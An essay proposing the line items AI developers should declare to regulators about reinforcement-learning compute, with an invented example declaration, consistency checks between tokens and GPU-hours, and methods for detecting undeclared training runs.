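No current rule requires developers to report RL compute separately, and a separate total would not prevent most of the errors outsiders have made so far. Erdil's estimate for R1-Zero was wrong because it used the wrong number of rollouts. A forecast for Phi-4-reasoning-plus fails unless the forecaster knows which model wrote its training examples. A declaration would need about a dozen figures to let outsiders predict test scores, and developers already have most of them because they can't run the training without them.

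The closest thing to a published schedule is the list of records that Erben and colleagues want developers to keep on each training phase and the model's architecture. They write that a basic estimate needs only two numbers per phase, the active parameters and the total training tokens. Those numbers are enough for pretraining, but in RL they leave out the compute used to generate rollouts.

A line item in the table is essential if a forecast can go badly wrong without it. The others refine the estimate or help an inspector check it. The last column shows whether each item comes from a published proposal or follows from a known error or an experimental result.

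| Line | Error it removes | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its pretraining FLOP | Treating models on different bases as alike | Essential | Erben and colleagues for the FLOP; the name inferred from Composer 2 |
| Source of the SFT examples | Missing skills that came from another model's RL | Essential | Inferred from Phi-4-reasoning-plus and R1 |
| SFT compute | A small gap in the total | Refines | Erben and colleagues |
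| RL tokens generated, tokens trained on, updates per token | RL compute wrong by up to a hundredfold | Essential | Erben and colleagues for tokens trained on; the rest inferred from R1-Zero |
| Active parameters | Counting idle parameters, an 18-fold error for V3 | Essential | Erben and colleagues |
| GPU-hours for generation and for updates | Errors of tenfold or more in converting hours to FLOP | Refines, and serves as a check | Erben and colleagues for hours per phase; the split within RL inferred from timing studies |
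| Grader and teacher inference | Undercounting RL, usually by less than a third | Refines | Erben and colleagues count most of it |
| Task types | Expecting gains in the wrong subjects | Essential | Inferred from R1's uneven scores |
| Typical rollout length | Wrong guesses about chip speed | Refines | Erben and colleagues, for training data in general |
| Scores at several points during RL | Not knowing whether the run had levelled off | Essential | Inferred from Khatri and colleagues |
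| Token budget for each score | Up to 30 points for a tenfold error in the budget | Essential | McFadyen and colleagues, for test reports |

### The base model and the fine-tuning examples

The first line should name the base model and give its pretraining FLOP. Together these indicate how broad the model's knowledge is likely to be and how well it will respond to RL. The name is needed as well as the FLOP figure because Tan's Qwen and Llama models of similar size responded quite differently to the same RL. Cursor first announced Composer 2 without naming its base, so outsiders could not have looked up the base's pretraining FLOP.

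The amount of SFT compute is almost useless as a predictor, as DeepSeek's Dev1 showed. A declaration would instead need to name the model that wrote the training examples and give the number of tokens it wrote. R1's entry would refer to R1-Zero and its 101,000 chip-hours of RL, and Phi's would refer to o3-mini.

A developer that buys examples through a paid service can fill in this line, because it knows which model it called and how many tokens it received, even if it can't work out the FLOP. It may not know the origin of examples that it collected from the public web. "Unknown" would still be a useful answer, because readers would then know not to treat the developer's own RL as the only source of the model's reasoning.

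### The RL run

RL compute depends on the number of tokens generated, the share of them used in training and the number of updates that used each one. Declaring these figures along with the number of active parameters would remove most of the guesswork from an outside estimate.

A declaration would also need to count the tokens a model reads when it uses tools. When a model searches the web or runs code during a rollout, it has to read the results, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* adds that it may also have to reread the earlier conversation as the context grows. Suppose a rollout has 20 turns that each add 2,000 tokens. If the software rereads everything so far before each new turn, it processes 380,000 extra tokens to produce a rollout of 40,000. At 2N per token, the rereading takes 760,000N operations, compared with 320,000N for producing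 the rollout and training on it once. The usual 8ND estimate would then be too low by a factor of 3.4. Software that stores the results of earlier reading avoids most of this, but an outsider needs the count of tokens read to tell whether the developer's software does so.

Developers may object to publishing the number of active parameters. Erben and colleagues note that developers can regard architecture and dataset size as proprietary, and consider chip utilisation less sensitive. Part of the problem goes away if readers mainly want to know how RL compares with pretraining. Let D be the pretraining tokens, T the tokens generated in RL, f the share of them used in updates and K the number of updates per token used. For a simple run without a model grader, the ratio is

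$$\frac{\text{RL compute}}{\text{pretraining compute}} = \frac{2NT + 6NfKT}{6ND} = \frac{T(1 + 3fK)}{3D}$$

The number of active parameters, N, cancels out of the ratio between the two stages' compute because both stages train the same model. A developer could publish the ratio and give N only to the regulator.

GPU-hours need two entries because rollout generation and weight updates run at very different speeds. Many developers could read both from their cluster records. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an RL run on one cluster, split at launch into a small group of machines for updates and a larger group for generation. Khatri and colleagues also used separate GPUs for the two jobs. For very large clusters, Erben and colleagues suggest reporting averages instead of a log for each chip, because at 100,000 GPUs some hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

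Another team may have the records for some generation hours. *ROSE* (2026), which proposes running rollouts on chips that normally serve customers, describes companies where separate teams operate the RL and serving machines. A developer that used serving chips for an RL run would have to add those hours to the generation line.

Grading belongs on its own line because the compute it uses varies widely. A program that checks answers adds almost no FLOP. A grader as large as the model that reads a 20,000-token rollout and then writes 2,000 tokens of judgement adds 44,000N operations to the 160,000N for the rollout, or about 28%. Declared hours can also omit grading. The Mellum2 developers could run their whole checking system on a separate cluster, which a count based on the RL cluster would leave out.

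### Lines that connect compute to scores

The line for task types should give the share of RL tokens spent on each subject, because RL improves some subjects much more than others. The number of tasks is a poor substitute, as Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5 showed. The categories also need to be fairly narrow, because "code" would cover both fixing bugs and finding security holes, which a regulator would want to tell apart.

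A declaration should give both the average rollout length and the limit, because a few very long rollouts can hold up a whole group of chips. The number of rollouts per question would refine the compute estimate slightly. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), which experimented on a model with 1 billion parameters, runs with 5 and with 64 rollouts per question usually ended at similar scores, but the runs with 5 used compute more efficiently early in training.

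The most valuable line for forecasting is a short series of scores, each with the RL compute used up to that point. Even researchers seldom publish scores and compute together. The rollout survey compared 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient, and only 12 reported gains both in how efficiently rollouts run and in how much rollout work the model needs to learn. Erben and colleagues mention the related idea of a regulator asking a developer to predict its model's test results from early evaluations. A declared series of scores would let the regulator check how accurate such predictions are.

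The tests add little compute. Five rounds at the scale Khatri and colleagues used would take 80,000 rollouts, while a large RL run now probably generates hundreds of millions. The tests have to use problems the model did not train on. In the RL Excursions experiments, two runs that differed only in random seed had almost identical rewards during training, but one improved on new problems and the other barely did.

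A declaration would also need to list the token budget and the rules for attempts with each score, since a larger budget can raise a score as much as a lot of extra RL.

### An invented declaration

The figures below are invented, and no developer has published a declaration like this. The chips are roughly as fast as an H100.

| Line | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Base model | The developer's own, 200 billion active parameters |
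| Pretraining | 20 trillion tokens, 22 million GPU-hours |
| SFT | 50 billion tokens, written by the developer's previous model |
| RL tokens generated | 10 trillion |
| RL tokens trained on | 10 trillion, one update each |
| RL GPU-hours | 56 million for generation, 11 million for updates |
| Grading | Programs for 80% of tokens; a model with 50 billion active parameters reads the rest |
| Task types, by share of tokens | Programming 70%, mathematics 20%, science 10% |
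| Rollout length | 20,000 tokens on average, limit 100,000 |
| Scores on held-out programming problems | 20% before RL; 33%, 43%, 52% and 57% after 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 trillion tokens |
| Token budget for the scores | 100,000 tokens, one attempt per problem |

The token count method gives 6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion, or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for pretraining. Generating the RL tokens takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and updating the model on them takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, so RL totals 1.6 × 10²⁵, or 67% of pretraining. SFT adds only about 6 × 10²² and the grader about 2 × 10²³, each less than 1% of pretraining.

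A developer that declared only "10 trillion RL tokens" would leave a wide range open.

| How the developer used the 10 trillion tokens | RL compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Discarded half, then one update | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 42% |
| One update on every token | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 67% |
| Two updates on every token | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 117% |

A single total would hide much of this. With half the tokens discarded, total training compute is about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 4.0 × 10²⁵. This 15% difference is well inside the 30% margin the European Commission allows, even though RL compute has fallen by more than a third.

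The unit matters even more, because the developer could truthfully report RL compute as two-thirds of pretraining, measured in operations, or three times pretraining, measured in GPU-hours. The figures differ because the chips doing generation run at about 2% of their peak and the others at about 30%.

A reader can now predict that the model's broad knowledge should be close to that of other recent models with about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining on similar data. Its programming skill is still improving, but slowly, since the last three doublings of RL added 10, 9 and 5 points. A saturating curve of the kind Khatri and colleagues fitted matches the declared scores with a ceiling of about 60%. On that curve, another 10 trillion tokens would add about two points, which is no more than the margin of error on a fitted ceiling. More RL of the same kind would therefore bring little gain for the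 compute used, and a forecaster should expect any large improvement in the next model to come from a new base or a new recipe. The RL total alone would not support that forecast, because a run that was still improving quickly could have the same total.

The mathematics score is much harder to predict. The declaration lists two trillion tokens of mathematics but no scores for that subject, and the programming curve is not reliable evidence about it. For law or medicine, which had no RL, the best guess is the one based on pretraining, but it is more uncertain because RL on some subjects can raise or lower scores on others.

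The forecast also holds only for the declared token budget. With a million tokens per problem, the gain might be large or almost zero, depending on where scores on this kind of problem level off. A second series of scores at a larger budget would show which, and it would require no further training.

The SFT entry refers to the declaration for the developer's previous model. If that declaration doesn't exist, the compute behind part of the new model's skill goes unreported.

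### RL during pretraining

The schedule assumes that pretraining ends before RL begins, but that may not remain true. In the RL Excursions experiments, researchers pretrained a model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and ran RL on each copy. For the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from about 2% to 18%. From about 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on that test. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, RL improved every copy by 5 to 10 points but never matched the versions that had SFT.

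Early RL was also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a lot and others not at all, and the published scores for those stages come from the best of four runs. A developer that declared only its best run would make its RL look more dependable than it was.

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* also cites several attempts to run RL on pretraining text. For example, a model might write some reasoning and then guess the next word of a web page, and a program would reward a correct guess. A schedule that divides compute by date or project name would have no clear place for this, so it is better to divide by the kind of operation. A token belongs in the RL lines if the model generated it and a grader scored the result, and under pretraining if it came from existing text and the model learned only to predict it. Training software computes the two kinds of update differently,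 so a developer should be able to keep separate counts even if they alternate every few minutes.

Each score in the series would need to come with two running totals, pretraining tokens and RL tokens. Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiments that the same amount of RL adds more to a model that has had more pretraining. GPU-hours would be harder to separate if the same chips did both jobs, so the declaration would then depend more on the token counts.

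### Several releases from one base

Developers also build successive releases on the same base model, as Cursor did with Composer 2 and 2.5. A new release may continue from the previous one's weights or start again from the base, which can make a large difference to its total RL compute. Suppose the invented developer announces a second model with 5 trillion RL tokens, each used once. Those tokens take 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of pretraining. If the second model continued from the first, its RL total is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as its pretraining. An outsider who knew only about the 5 trillion tokens could underestimate that total by a factor of three.

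A declaration should therefore name the exact checkpoint that training started from and list the RL it inherited separately from the new RL. For a model merged from several specialised versions of one base, Erben and colleagues similarly count the base once and add the training unique to each version. The same rule works for successive releases, with the pretraining listed once and a line added beneath it for each release. Readers could then see RL accumulate on an old base even if no single release used much.

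Erben and colleagues recommend filing shortly before pretraining, again when training is complete and again when the model is final. The first filing can cover the base model but hardly any of the RL line items, because the developer may not decide on the RL until it has tested the base. Later releases on the same base also leave less time for advance notice, because the developer can skip the architectural design and some of the scaling experiments. A filing before each large RL run would fit this pattern better than one before each new base.

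### Checking tokens against GPU-hours

A regulator that receives all these line items can check some of them against others. In the invented declaration, 10 trillion tokens over 56 million GPU-hours is about 50 tokens per second per chip. That is believable, since Nvidia's figure for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a slightly larger model, was probably 32. If the developer had declared the same tokens with a tenth of the hours, each chip would have needed to generate about 500 tokens per second, and the regulator could ask the developer to explain that rate.

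This check can detect a token count that is too high for the declared GPU-hours, but not one that is too low. A developer that left out most of its rollouts would appear to be running its chips slowly, which is normal in RL.

Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between the token-based and hardware-based estimates as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. R1-Zero would be at or beyond that limit, because its chip-hours give 10 to 20 times as many operations as its rollouts if we assume the same utilisation as in pretraining. Nothing suggests that DeepSeek misreported either figure. A fair test would need a utilisation rate measured during RL, which the regulator could obtain by running the declared model on similar chips with rollouts of the declared length.

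An inspector with more access could re-run part of a declared workload to confirm that the operator really ran it, a method discussed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). RL seems well suited to this, because the training software needs the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. The inspector could load a saved checkpoint, pass a sample of the rollouts through it and see whether the probabilities match, allowing for small numerical differences between software. For the invented run, checking 1% of the tokens would take 4 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.25% of the RL compute. A match would show that the declared rollouts are genuine, though the operator could still have run others that it didn't declare.

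Benchmark scores are a weaker check. If the finished model does much better on programming problems than the declared series implies, the developer may have left out some RL, but it may also have found a better training recipe or used examples from a stronger model. Separate line items would rule out some of these explanations, and the regulator would have to ask about the rest.

### Finding undeclared RL

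Finding an undeclared run is harder, and RL adds to the difficulty because proposals for detecting large training runs rely on signs of pretraining. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists chip count, steady use near peak speed, and particular patterns of communication between chips. Erben and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could look for customers with tens of thousands of chips on a fast network.

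Generating rollouts shows few of these signs. Chips run far below their peak, and a group of chips just large enough to hold the model can generate rollouts while exchanging little data with other groups. Erben and colleagues note that developers can spread ordinary inference over smaller, separate sites, and the same should be true of rollouts. The serving clusters described in ROSE may be in separate data centres, connected by links much slower than those inside a training cluster.

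If the invented developer did its RL over 60 days, it would need about 39,000 chips for generation, possibly at several sites, and about 7,700 for updates. Its pretraining over the same period would have taken about 15,000 chips in one place. Anyone searching for large linked clusters would be looking for one about half the size of the pretraining cluster, even though the RL used three times as many GPU-hours.

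Recent experiments try to distinguish workloads by the electricity a chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of an Nvidia H200 chip running seventeen language models and a range of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training from inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The step that updates the weights was especially easy to recognise.

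Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector only to the work an operator had declared (generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle) and had it flag everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

Both experiments used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. He reports that earlier classifiers did noticeably worse against some kinds of disguise they had not encountered. His own detector depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work and can fail silently if that recording is bad. An alarm also proves only that the chip did something undeclared, because the detector reacted the same way to a run that discarded all its updates and so could not have taught a model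 anything.

Neither approach was designed to distinguish RL rollouts from ordinary inference. Both have a reasonable chance of detecting RL's weight updates, which should look much like other training. But a chip generating rollouts processes prompts and generates text, which is the work that Kimpson's detector learned to accept. His recordings contained no RL, so it is only a prediction that the detector would accept rollouts too, but there is no obvious reason why a chip would draw current differently when generating a rollout than when answering a customer.

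Changes to the weights may be a better clue. A company serving customers usually keeps the same weights for days or weeks, while the chips generating text for R1-Zero's training received new weights about every 18 minutes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests detecting training by watching for repeated changes to weights in memory, and estimates that a working method would take up to three years to develop. It describes number precision as too unreliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes among its safeguards a rule that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. A stream of slightly different models generating text would be hard to reconcile with that rule unless the operator had declared the RL run.

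A regulator could also compare the total text a company generates for customers, its own staff and declared rollouts with what its chips produced. The declared text should account for most of it. The remainder would put only a loose limit on undeclared RL, because chip speeds vary so much. Kimpson cites related work in which an estimate of hidden compute from power draw became much tighter once the inspector could re-run the declared work, so comparing totals and re-running declared work may be more useful together.

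Physical measurements such as power readings and chip counts cannot verify some of the essential line items, including whether a rollout was about algebra or computer security and which company's model wrote the SFT examples. For these items, a regulator would have to rely on the developer's records and on employees willing to report false records. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for those employees.
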